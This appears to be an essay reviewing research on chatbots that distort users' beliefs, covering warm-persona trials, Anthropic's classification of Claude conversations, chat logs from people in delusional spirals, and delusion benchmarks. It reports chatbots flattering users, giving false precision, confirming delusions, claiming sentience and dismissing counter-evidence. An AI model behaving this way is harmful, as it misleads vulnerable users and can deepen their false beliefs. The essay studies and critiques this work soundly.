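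Kirk and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that weeks of conversation can change a belief. They used a "steering vector", a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make the same Llama model behave more like a friend or more like a tool. The friendlier versions' replies included jokes, expressions of feeling and claims to have experiences of their own. After four weeks, people who had talked to the friendlier versions rated the likelihood that AI is truly conscious 4.93 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people who had talked to the colder versions. Most still thought AI was not conscious. In a parallel trial, people had a single conversation, and a month later the difference was 0.88 points and not statistically significant. This suggests that repetition mattered, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

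Philosophers disagree about whether AI could be conscious, so nobody can score these answers as right or wrong. But the question was about AI assistants in general, so the correct answer was the same for everybody. The groups differed only because of how one model had talked to them, which is poor evidence about consciousness. At least one group must have changed its beliefs for a bad reason, but we can't tell from this comparison which one, since the colder versions may have lowered belief. The warmer versions were also more sycophantic. On a standard test, the friendliest setting the researchers tried gave sycophantic answers 88.6% of the time and the coldest 36.9%, although the trial itself used somewhat milder settings.

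The same researchers recorded how strongly participants supported a British policy, and how informed they felt about it, before and after each political conversation. The chatbot always argued for the policy. The researchers plan to report the results in another paper, which could show whether the effects of daily persuasion accumulate or wear off.

### Wiped memory

The chatbots in the three-week trial had no memory of earlier sessions. Many commercial chatbots now remember their users, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that such personalisation can increase sycophancy. A chatbot with memory can praise a user's progress on a theory he described in an earlier session. If the chatbot has no memory, the user has to explain the theory again and may get a different reaction.

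Two of the trials randomly assigned whether the chatbot had memory, and memory made less difference than this would suggest. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had no significant effect on how engaging people found the chatbot or on their emotional health, but it raised their ratings of how conscious AI seemed by 4.53 points out of 100.

Akbulut and colleagues came closest to using a task with a known answer. At the end of the five days, participants listed unusual uses for a household object. The AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Participants whose chatbot had remembered them accepted only 0.12 more impossible suggestions on average than those whose chatbot had no personal information (interval −0.27 to 0.51). They may also have accepted slightly more of the plausible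 suggestions, which does not indicate poor judgement. Because every participant had spent five days with a chatbot, the task cannot show whether doing so made people more gullible.

These results make it less likely that memory alone would have reversed the null findings on humility. They don't show what happens when a user returns every night to the same cherished belief with a chatbot that remembers it. A spiral like those in Chandra and colleagues' simulations has little chance to build over twelve conversations on changing topics, with nothing carried over between them.

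### Averages and the people they hide

The three-week trial is fairly reassuring about the typical user, but much less so about a minority who may be more strongly affected. If flattery lowered humility by a full standard deviation in one user out of ten and had no effect on the rest, the group's average would fall by only 0.1, which is within the trial's interval. The interval's lower limit of −0.15 is even compatible with 15% of users losing a full standard deviation, or 5% losing three.

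Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether their main results were stronger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, and found that they were not. Such checks can reveal a vulnerable minority only if the researchers have measured the trait that makes those people vulnerable. They are also imprecise, because when a trial splits its participants into two equal halves, the standard error of the difference between the halves' effects is twice that of the overall effect. The researchers had planned to let each person's trend over the weeks vary in their statistical models, but the final models allowed only for different starting levels, so the results do not show who was getting worse.

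The trial could also count the people who deteriorate. Suppose 5% of people using the neutral chatbot drop in humility past a threshold fixed in advance. If flattery pushes a further 5% of its users past that threshold, about 34 of 340 people in the flattering group will cross it, compared with 17 of 340 in the neutral group. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. If the additional 17 people each fell by two standard deviations, the group's average would fall by only 0.1 standard deviations, which the trial could easily miss.

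Luettgau and colleagues used this kind of count for depression and anxiety. Two to three weeks after the conversation, about 6% to 8% of people had moved into the clinical range or become reliably worse, at similar rates whether they had received personal advice or talked about hobbies. Without the hobbies group, readers might have blamed the advice for all of these cases. Only about a ninth of the participants talked about hobbies, however, which limits the precision of the comparison. If that was about 256 people, the trial could not rule out about three extra cases per hundred people advised.

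Kirk and colleagues instead followed each person's path over the four weeks. They looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but felt sadder when the week's conversations ended, which they regard as a sign of dependency. This pattern appeared in 23% of participants and was more common with the friendlier versions, with one additional case for every 23 people exposed to them (one-sided p = 0.025). The 23% is a poor estimate of how many people were dependent, because even the slightest upward or downward slope counted. Random noise in these slopes should affect all versions alike, however, so it does not easily explain the difference between them. In a trial about belief, the same method could identify people whose certainty rises while their accuracy stays the same.

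All these trials are too small to detect very rare harms. If three weeks of flattery led one user in a thousand into a serious false belief, there would be a 71% chance that nobody in a group of 341 was affected.

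## Rating 1.5 million conversations for distorted beliefs

A chatbot company can search its own records for harms too rare to show up in trials. For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and three colleagues used language models to rate a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They were studying "disempowerment", which includes distorted beliefs as well as users letting the chatbot make their moral judgements or personal decisions.

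Two of the ratings concern beliefs. Reality distortion potential is whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, and actualised reality distortion is whether the user's own messages show that it did. The models rated reality distortion potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300) and identified actualised reality distortion in 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100).

### How the models rated a conversation

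Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first discarded attempts at misuse and plainly irrelevant conversations, such as debugging and simple factual questions. It was instructed to keep anything doubtful, and it kept 110,233 conversations (7.35%), which the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 then rated in detail.

Sharma and colleagues checked what the first step missed by running both models on 5,000 conversations that users had shared with Anthropic as feedback. Haiku discarded 11.7% of the conversations that Opus rated as having moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment, and a larger share of those it rated mild.

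Opus rated each remaining conversation at one of four levels of reality distortion potential. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the examples come from the instructions to the model.

| Level | What the chatbot does | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and admits uncertainty | Tells a user with headaches that a brain tumour is unlikely and recommends a doctor | Nearly all |
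| Mild | Lets small errors or doubtful claims pass | Says there has been "a lot of debate" about whether 5G masts cause COVID | 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs repeatedly, or once when the stakes are high | Agrees that a neighbour could well be spying through the user's television | 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or presents inventions as fact | Praises a plan to invest life savings according to the phases of the moon | 1 in 1,300 |

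The level also depends on how confident the chatbot sounds and whether the user pushes back. Role-play does not count, but confident claims about what someone else is secretly thinking do, because the chatbot cannot know.

If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for actualised distortion. It could answer yes only if the user explicitly said they had become convinced of something false, acted on it, or regretted believing it. The default answer was "Unknown". The 0.048% is about 720 conversations, a tenth of the roughly 7,200 with moderate or severe reality distortion potential.

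### Validation and false precision

Opus wrote a description of each of those 7,200 conversations, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions by content into 132 groups. A language model then summarized each group. Sycophantic validation was the most common way the chatbot might have distorted beliefs. The second most common was false precision, or giving exact answers to questions that nobody could answer exactly, such as telling a user that there is an 80% chance a former partner will come back. Outright fabrication was less common.

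The most common subject was other people's mental states. In one group of conversations, users asked about someone's glances, emoji and the timing of their text messages, and the chatbot told users that the person was in love with them. In another, it told users that their spouses were manipulative or abusive, based only on the users' accounts. Other groups concerned the future, the user's own identity or abilities, and facts about the world.

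The severe groups included users who believed they were divine beings or that intelligence agencies were stalking them. The theorist who thinks he has overturned relativity would fit better in a group rated moderate, in which the chatbot praised supposed breakthroughs in physics and mathematics. The mild and moderate levels are therefore closest to subclinical harm, while many severe cases resemble the delusions that psychiatrists already study.

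In most groups, users sought validation and built on it, and their claims became more elaborate as the conversation went on. This resembles the feedback in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. Users rarely tested their beliefs against reality, but the rating scale partly guarantees this result, because one sign of severe potential is that the user hardly ever pushes back. The frequencies are also rough, because Opus coded summaries of groups that averaged about 55 conversations, not the individual conversations. If a summary mentioned false precision, for example, every conversation in that group was counted.

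### Users liked these conversations

Claude.ai users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. About 80% of the ratings in the feedback sample were positive. The share was above average for conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential and for those with signs of actualised reality distortion.

Conversations with actualised distortion of values or actions had below-average approval, which is unsurprising because they generally counted only if the user expressed regret. For distorted beliefs, the user only had to be convinced, and someone who is happy to believe that a colleague secretly loves them, for example, has good reason to press thumbs up.

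User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect distorted beliefs. We also can't tell from them whether users preferred distortion to accuracy, because users weren't shown a more careful reply for comparison. They may have liked the warmth or the hours of attention. Developers often use ratings like these to build "preference models", which score replies during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one by using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. This neither greatly increased nor greatly reduced the share of disempowering replies.

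### Within one level

To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 English-language conversations from the feedback data on seven scales, three for kinds of disempowerment and four for related conditions such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. Opus gave the same level as the person in 74.29% of the 350 ratings and was within one level in 96.29%.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks. If the person used all four levels equally often, a program that picked levels at random would come within one level 62.5% of the time, and one that always answered "mild" would do so 75% of the time. Opus did much better than either, but agreement "within one level" doesn't separate "none" from "mild" or "mild" from "moderate", which are the distinctions that matter for research on subclinical harm.

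Small errors at these boundaries could change the measured rates a lot. Opus rated about 78,000 of the conversations that reached it "none" and about 25,000 "mild". If Opus had wrongly rated as "mild" one in ten conversations that deserved "none", about a third of the mild ratings would be mistakes. Errors in the other direction would miss real cases, as Haiku's filtering already did, so the true rate of mild potential could be higher or lower than 1 in 60.

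Only 50 of the 350 ratings concerned reality distortion potential. With so few, an exact agreement rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Because only one person rated the conversations, there is no way to tell whether two people would have agreed with each other more often. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study of advice, human assistants agreed with the model more often than with one another, so some disagreement may be unavoidable.

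Opus also judged conversations with Claude models, including some with Opus 4.5 itself. If these models make the same error about a supplement, one may recommend it to a user and another may fail to flag the recommendation. Using models from several companies and a panel of human experts as raters would make such shared errors easier to find.

The check on actualised distortion was much weaker. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the instructions until the model agreed with them on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a rater that often gave false positives would have produced many obvious ones when they searched the larger dataset. But if Opus wrongly answered yes in just one out of twenty of the 7,200 conversations, about half of the 720 positive results would be false.

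### When most conversations are harmless

As with the psychosis-risk questionnaire given to Chinese students, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when true cases are rare, even if the classifier is very accurate. Suppose that 0.076% of conversations, or 760 in a million, really have severe potential, and that a classifier flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of the others (its specificity).

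It flags 684 of the 760 true cases. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,240 conversations, which adds 999 false positives. Only about 41% of its 1,683 flags are correct.

This example shows the problem but doesn't describe the study. The hypothetical classifier would flag 0.168% of conversations, whereas the study's actual process flagged 0.076%, including any false positives. False positives could make up a large part of that 0.076%, but they can't exceed it, which a commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage* suspected they might. The next table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and shows what 760 flags per million would mean at different levels of specificity.

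| Specificity | False flags per million | Correct flags per million | Share of flags that are right | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 760 | 100% | 0.084% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 660 | 87% | 0.073% |
| 99.95% | 500 | 260 | 34% | 0.029% |
| 99.93% | 700 | 60 | 8% | 0.007% |

This specificity is for the whole process. Haiku's filtering helps, because a harmless conversation becomes a false flag only if Haiku passes it on and Opus then rates it as severe. Out of every million conversations, only about 73,500 reached Opus, so 500 false flags would mean that Opus wrongly rated about 1 in 150 of these as severe. A check of 50 conversations is too small to detect an error rate that low, because even if Opus made no such mistake in 50 harmless conversations, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

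Wrongly flagging a moderate conversation as severe would matter less than other false flags, because the conversation would still be worrying. Moderate conversations are about five times as common as severe ones, and the line between them is blurred. If Opus had rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, these would make up roughly half of the severe flags, and the 0.076% would be too high.

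The most direct check would be to read a few hundred flagged conversations and count how many were flagged correctly. Researchers kept the main sample private and did not read it, but they could read conversations that users had shared as feedback. If readers confirmed 160 out of 200 flags, about 80% of all flags in the feedback conversations would be right, give or take six percentage points. The share of correct flags might be lower in ordinary use, where distortion is probably rarer.

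### What a transcript shows about a belief

A transcript is good evidence of what the chatbot said to the user, but much weaker evidence of what the user came to believe.

Suppose a woman asks whether her husband's late nights mean he is having an affair, and the chatbot tells her that he certainly is. It is reasonable to rate this as potentially distorting, because the certainty is unjustified even if he is unfaithful. But actualised distortion requires a false belief, and neither the chatbot nor the model rating the conversation can check whether he was having an affair. This problem affects much of the data, because other people's thoughts and feelings were the most common subject.

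Suppose she replies, "You've opened my eyes." She may have just been convinced, or she may have believed it for months and be pleased to hear someone agree. Under the instructions, deepening an existing false belief counts as actualised distortion. But one conversation seldom shows how firmly she held the belief before, and it never shows how firmly she would hold it now if she had talked to her sister instead. People also say things to a chatbot that they don't mean.

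If she closes the window without replying, the transcript shows even less. She may later dismiss the idea, or she may hire a lawyer. Opus would mark the conversation "Unknown" in either case, and it would not count towards the 0.048%. A user's silence is therefore not evidence that the conversation did no harm.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that their figures for actualised distortion are probably a lower bound. This is reasonable for silent users, but it does not account for false alarms or for users who would have believed the same thing without Claude, so the number of people whom the chatbot actually misled could be higher or lower than they report. Opus also did not look for actualised distortion in conversations with only mild potential, unless they had moderate or severe potential of another kind, so someone whom the chatbot had gently encouraged into a bad investment could easily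 go uncounted.

Transcripts offer some evidence of self-correction, such as when a user asks for counter-arguments, reports the result of a test or returns to admit a mistake. The raters sensibly distinguished users who challenged a specific claim from users who asked "are you sure?" and then accepted it anyway. However, a user who believes a chatbot too readily may still check everything with a doctor, and one who argues with it for an hour may come away more stubborn. To measure accuracy or calibration, researchers would have to contact users afterwards and ask them questions with known answers. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, randomised trials and analysis of several conversations from the same user. In other research, people who reported delusional spirals have shared longer chat histories.

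### Conversations are not people

The study cannot show how many people are affected, because one person may have hundreds of conversations. Suppose each user has 1,000 conversations a year and 0.076% of conversations have severe potential. If these were spread randomly across users, about 53% of users would have at least one in a year. If they all came from users who had them half the time, only about 1 user in 660 would be affected. The second pattern is probably closer to the truth, since the same beliefs and troubles tend to recur, but the data do not show how close.

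The choice of unit can change a published figure considerably. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations for a later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, and had roughly 639,000 left after filtering for unique users.

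Rates also depend on what people use a chatbot for. About 40% of the Claude.ai conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle did. A chatbot whose users mostly discuss their relationships could therefore have a much higher overall rate even if it gave the same replies. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, but this assumes that its users and model resemble Claude's.

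The later Anthropic study reported much larger percentages because it measured the chatbot's behaviour, not whether the user might be misled. According to the results quoted by Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was proportionate, so the 9% and the 0.076% are not estimates of the same harm.

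### The rise after May 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in 563,612 feedback conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the period, rising sharply after May 2025. Signs of actualised reality distortion reached about 1% of feedback conversations in August and then partly declined. The same raters scored every month, so a change in rating method does not explain the rise.

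The increase began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which makes the new models an obvious possible cause. But the increase built up gradually over several months, and Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. A new model could still have had an indirect effect by attracting different users or encouraging people to confide in it.

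A change in what people talked about may also explain part of the rise, but not all of it. Sensitive subjects took up a growing share of the feedback, but potential for disempowerment also rose within those subjects. Signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis or isolation, increased too. Users may have been more troubled or more willing to talk about their troubles, or troubled users may have become more likely to press the feedback buttons.

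Better models could have raised the rate of disempowerment potential by making fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 20 have potential for disempowerment and 240 are complaints about ordinary mistakes such as faulty code. If the complaints fall to 140 and nothing else changes, the 20 conversations make up 2.2% of the total instead of 2%. The actual share of negative ratings fell by about as much as in this example, from 24.3% in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later. An increase of about a tenth in the rate seems too small to account for the sharp rise, though the mix of positive ratings may also have changed.

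These explanations can all be partly true. The feedback data cannot separate them because both the models and the people who chose to give feedback changed. A sudden change of model can sometimes be a natural experiment, but only if researchers can follow comparable users before and after it.

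## Chat logs of people who reported delusional spirals

Anthropic's sample consisted of separate conversations, so it could not show how one person's belief grew over months. That requires a long run of chats from the same user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them, or from their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The paper studies delusional spirals, in which user and chatbot appear to strengthen each other's false claims. These cases are much more serious than subclinical distortion, and one of the 19 people died by suicide. But the logs include what people wrote before things went badly wrong, when some of them may have resembled milder cases.

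### Recruitment and coding

Some participants answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organization for people harmed by chatbots. SPIRALS, the Stanford research project behind the study, asks visitors to its website, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions and some that were unreadable or not in English.

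The logs range from 125 to 121,415 messages. The longest contains almost a third of all messages, and the three longest together contain 57%. Percentages of all messages therefore mostly reflect a few very heavy users.

After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 28 codes, 18 for chatbot behavior and 10 for user behavior. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes, and the researchers counted high scores as matches.

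To check the model, three people labelled each of 560 messages. Agreement, measured with kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.613 among the people and 0.566 between the model and the majority of them. The model also tended to flag too much, which kappa doesn't show. In the 280 messages drawn at random, the model found 49 matches, and the majority agreed with only 19 of them. The majority found 25 in all, about half as many. This is a reason to treat the percentages as rough, but the ratio can't be used to correct any single rate because it is an average over very different codes.

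### What the logs contained

The model classified 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. It classified 37.5% of the chatbot's messages as attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas, and 21.2% as claiming or implying that the chatbot was sentient. The paper reports in one place that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, and in another that more than 80% were. Nine logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. The researchers listed discussions of AI sentience as a theme in nine logs, although all 19 users wrote at some point as if the chatbot were sentient.

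Messages in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as many messages after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative point. Moore and colleagues suggest that such talk could keep people chatting or could result from chatting too much. People who are falling in love may also have more to say.

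### A model of mutual influence

Dohnány and colleagues call their theory of these spirals "bidirectional belief amplification". A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot, which tends to agree and to adapt to the conversation, treats it as reasonable. The user becomes more certain and says so, and the chatbot's next reply builds on that message. To test this, they had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worker whose team had not invited him to lunch and another copy play the chatbot. Across 300 conversations, paranoia in either one's messages predicted more paranoia in the other's next message. No human took part, so this shows only that two language models can produce such a loop.

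Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in the chat logs of 19 real users, recruited through the same channels. A language model had marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how much each endorsement changed the odds of a later one along four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages.

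For a user's message, the model is

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier endorsements, and z₂ is that of the user's own. The two β values show how strongly each influence counts. Each time the user writes, both influences are updated:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + endorsements since the user's last turn)

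Only the user's own previous message can count as a new endorsement for z₂. The influence fades at the decay rate λ and falls by half in ln 2/λ turns, its half-life. The equation for the chatbot's messages has the same form. The table shows the average estimates applied to a single endorsement.

| Path | Change in odds at the next turn | Change in odds five turns on | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
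| User to chatbot | × 3.5 | × 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to user | × 1.7 | × 1.0 | 0.81 |
| User to self | × 2.1 | × 1.3 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot to itself | × 2.6 | × 1.4 | 2.52 |

For a typical participant, one endorsement of a delusion by the user raises the chance of an endorsement in the chatbot's next reply from about 7% to 21%. One endorsement by the chatbot raises the chance of an endorsement in the user's next message from about 5% to 8%. Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbot's influence on users as longer-lasting than the users' influence on the chatbot, but its half-life is still less than one turn.

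The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest influence on average across the logs. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it, and each new endorsement could affect the user again. A chatbot therefore needs to be able to correct a mistake as well as avoid making one.

The model is of little use for studying lasting change, because it resets every influence to zero when a new conversation begins. If a man wakes up more convinced than he was the day before, the model can't link the change to the previous night's chat.

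### Why a better fit does not prove causation

To test whether the chatbot merely echoed delusions that users already had, the researchers fitted a one-way model, identical to the two-way model except that the chatbot had no influence on the user. The one-way model fitted the data worse. Twice the difference between the models' log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model predicts the labels, gives a chi-squared statistic of 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom. These correspond to the three quantities that only the two-way model estimates for the chatbot's influence on the user: its average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and its decay rate. If the chatbot's messages had no predictive value, the statistic would exceed 8 only about 5% of the time.

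Chance is therefore an implausible explanation, but the statistic is so large mainly because there were 180,921 user messages. On average, the two-way model gave the label that occurred a probability less than 1% higher, in relative terms, than the one-way model did.

The test also shows only that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next message after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Economists call this Granger causality, and despite its name it can occur without any causal influence. Suppose a man has privately believed for a week that his equation disproves relativity. He asks the chatbot what the equation means, which does not count as endorsing a delusion. The chatbot calls it a breakthrough, and he replies that he knew it all along. The chatbot's endorsement comes before his and helps predict it, even though he already held the belief when he asked the question.

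Errors in the labels could produce the same pattern. The language model missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional, and about a third of those it flagged were false positives. If it misses a user's delusional message and the chatbot echoes that message, the chatbot's reply will help to predict the user's next message even if the reply has no effect on him, because it contains information about him that his own label lacks. The labelling model was also given the three preceding messages for context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made it more likely to treat the user's "exactly!" as an endorsement.

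Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish causation and that it assumes the labels contain no errors. They rule out an experiment because provoking such delusions would be unethical. That objection is much weaker for experiments on number puzzles or mild overconfidence, in which researchers have already assigned people to different chatbots.

### A sample without unharmed users

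Since the researchers selected people who had come to harm, the logs cannot show how common such harm is. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* mentions almost 300 cases that the Human Line Project had documented, but these include only people who came forward, and nobody knows what share of all cases they represent.

The logs also cannot provide a threshold for early warning. Even if the chatbot had called the user's idea historic within the first week in all 19 logs, such praise might rarely precede a spiral. For example, if one chatbot user in ten receives such praise and one in 10,000 goes on to spiral, at most one in 1,000 of those praised will spiral. A limit on daily messages would have the same problem. To set either threshold, researchers would need logs from people who received the praise, or wrote as many messages, and came to no harm.

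Comparing each person's chats with their own earlier ones is more promising. Several logs cover more than two years, and half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so much of the use may have been fairly ordinary. Researchers could look at what changed shortly before the first false claim, but they would still need logs from unharmed users to find out whether the same changes often occur without a delusional spiral following.

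### Measures for milder cases

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that safety tests should follow the whole conversation instead of grading its last reply. They suggest recording how certainty shifts from turn to turn, what happens after a challenge, and how many turns pass before the first worrying sign. With long chat logs, researchers can track these measures over weeks, but milder cases need different coding categories. Mehta and colleagues counted only ideas that were impossible or highly implausible, a criterion that would exclude an unrealistic business plan.

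Instead, researchers could follow one claim and rate how firmly each message asserts it, from 0 to 10. The woman with the business plan might ask in the first week whether anyone would pay for her product (2) and write in the third that she has found a market everyone else has missed (7), a rise of 2.5 points a week. The researchers would also need to record what evidence she had received, since the rise could be justified if she had found ten paying customers in the meantime.

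Her response to doubt would be more revealing. Suppose her brother points out that two similar shops have closed, and her rating drops to 4. She has stopped correcting herself if it returns to 7 as soon as the chatbot tells her that he lacks vision, but not if it stays at 4 until she has found out why the shops closed. The slope over a month could be the same in both cases. The 28 codes include one for a chatbot that dismisses counter-evidence but none for a user who raises a doubt, and the mutual-influence model leaves out the chatbot's refusals and corrections. In one of the 19 logs, a user who believed that AI was sentient brought the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted the belief, and the chatbot dismissed them. A count of delusional messages misses this attempt at correction, which a separate code would have recorded.

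Attempts to check a claim elsewhere are harder to classify. One participant, convinced they could see into the future, decided to inform space agencies. Writing to experts counts as a check only if the person would accept being told they are wrong. Another participant tested a theory of telepathy by running experiments with the chatbot, which is not an independent check. Most real checks also don't appear in the logs, because someone who phones a physicist may never tell the chatbot.

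Recovery is the least documented part of these spirals. A log may stop because the user saw through the chatbot, went into hospital or switched to another app. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental-health harm, about half of them from relatives, partners and others close to the user. Eight reports mentioned recovery and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms, so the outcome is unknown for about four in five. The researchers classed 102 of the reports as involving delusions. Some of the other 83 may be closer to subclinical harm, and these people would be worth contacting again.

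### Replayed, scripted and simulated conversations

Other researchers use conversations like these to test chatbots. Three recent tests differ mainly in where the user's messages come from.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed passages of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people. The model under test wrote a reply to each user message. The researchers scored each reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion, then discarded it so that the next test continued from the original conversation.

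The original chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour in 86.2% of cases, but when the researchers ran GPT-4o on the same passages, its rate was 50.3%, even though GPT-4o had written most of the originals. Part of this drop is expected because the researchers had chosen passages in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a rerun won't reproduce every bad reply. Missing memory or hidden instructions may also explain some of the gap. The rerun is therefore a fairer baseline for newer models, and GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is still a large improvement on it. Adding 100 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for similar behaviour in the chatbot's earlier replies.

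The replay puts the tested model in the middle of a spiral from another chatbot's conversation. This is a good test of whether the model can back out, but a model that does badly might never have got into such a conversation by itself.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote a script of 30 daily messages in which a stressed man worries about data tracking and gradually becomes psychotic. They sent it to 15 models, and four psychology students rated when each model began to treat his messages as a possible sign of a mental-health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3 and GPT-4o on day 22, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and three others never did. GPT-5.1 Instant recognized the problem on day 7 but never advised him to take a break from the chatbot.

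Faster recognition is not always better, especially for healthy users. By day 3, the man had only described a night spent worrying that his devices were watching him and asked whether companies could influence people's habits. Many people could write the same after reading a newspaper. Sterna and colleagues also consider Haiku's response premature.

In the third test, the user can respond. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, had a language model imitate Reddit users, using five posts from each. These simulated users then held 34-turn conversations with three chatbots. A classifier rated how closely the language resembled posts from forums about experiences such as paranoia and feelings of unreality. The ratings rose over the conversation when the simulated users were based on people from those forums, but stayed level or fell when they were based on people from forums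 about subjects such as cooking and engineering.

This difference does not isolate the chatbot's effect, because the two groups began with different posts to imitate. A better comparison comes from a version in which the chatbot received the user's latest rating at every turn. Its replies became more cautious, and the ratings fell instead of rising. The chatbot's replies therefore affected the simulated user, but a language model playing a person may be much easier to sway than the person would be.

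| Test | User's messages | Can replies change what the user writes next? |
|---|---|---|
| *DelusionEval* | Real logs | No |
| Sterna and colleagues | Fixed script | No |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Language model imitating Reddit users | Yes, but the user is simulated |

### From a chatbot's score to its users

The man's lines in the scripted test are fixed, so he becomes psychotic even if the chatbot gives him perfect advice. A score from such a test therefore measures exposure, meaning what a user in that situation would read, not how reading it would affect them. Smoking machines have the same limitation. They gave low tar readings for "light" cigarettes, but many smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply. Chatbot users can likewise rephrase a question until a sceptical chatbot agrees, or dismiss a flattering reply.

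People can also read more agreement into a reply than it contains. A grader quoted in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) at first thought, because of ChatGPT's "fancy language", that it was reinforcing a delusion. On a closer reading, the grader saw that it kept repeating the same content. A user who never rereads the conversation might keep believing the chatbot agreed.

To connect scores with harm, researchers would need to know what the chatbot told each person and how that same person's beliefs changed. Morrin and colleagues propose asking users after a conversation how certain they are, whether they would consider counter-evidence and how strongly they want to continue. They would then track the users' sleep and behaviour. They also want to link donated transcripts to health records, including hospital admissions and changes in medication.

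Health records would help with severe cases, but they would miss a woman who lost her savings on a bad business plan and never saw a doctor. To detect milder harm, the follow-up would need to test how accurate people's beliefs are and how well they correct their own mistakes, before they use the chatbot and again some weeks afterwards. It would also have to include people who report no harm and people who stop using the chatbot. If chatbots with worse scores consistently left comparable users with less accurate or more rigid beliefs, developers could reasonably use the scores in place of some human trials.

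## The label "AI psychosis" and the cost of naming too early

Journalists usually call delusional spirals "AI psychosis", but the concern predates the term. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. His question was limited to one symptom in one vulnerable group. According to Hudon and Stip, Østergaard considers the chance that chatbots can fuel such delusions "quite high" and wants researchers to study it systematically.

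By September 2025, the phrase "AI psychosis" was common enough to interest people who track new words. O'Toole (2025), in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, noted its arrival on the American Dialect Society's mailing list and cited a WIRED article on the term. In that article, James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, called "psychosis" a misnomer and said "AI delusional disorder" would be better. Published accounts do mostly describe delusions, with far fewer hallucinations or signs of disordered thought (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*).

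Other people use the phrase much more broadly. Nielsen and Osler criticize a definition that covers any psychological symptoms that begin or worsen after intense or prolonged AI use. A man whose insomnia got worse after a week of late-night chats would qualify under it. The well-known cases they list under the label include the suicides of two teenagers, which they describe without mentioning delusions. *LLMs, Creativity, and Experience* describes a podcast guest who felt excited and agitated about AI coding assistants and told listeners, "If this resonates with you, you are experiencing AI psychosis." In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, the psychiatrist John Torous complains that people now apply the label whenever AI is involved at all.

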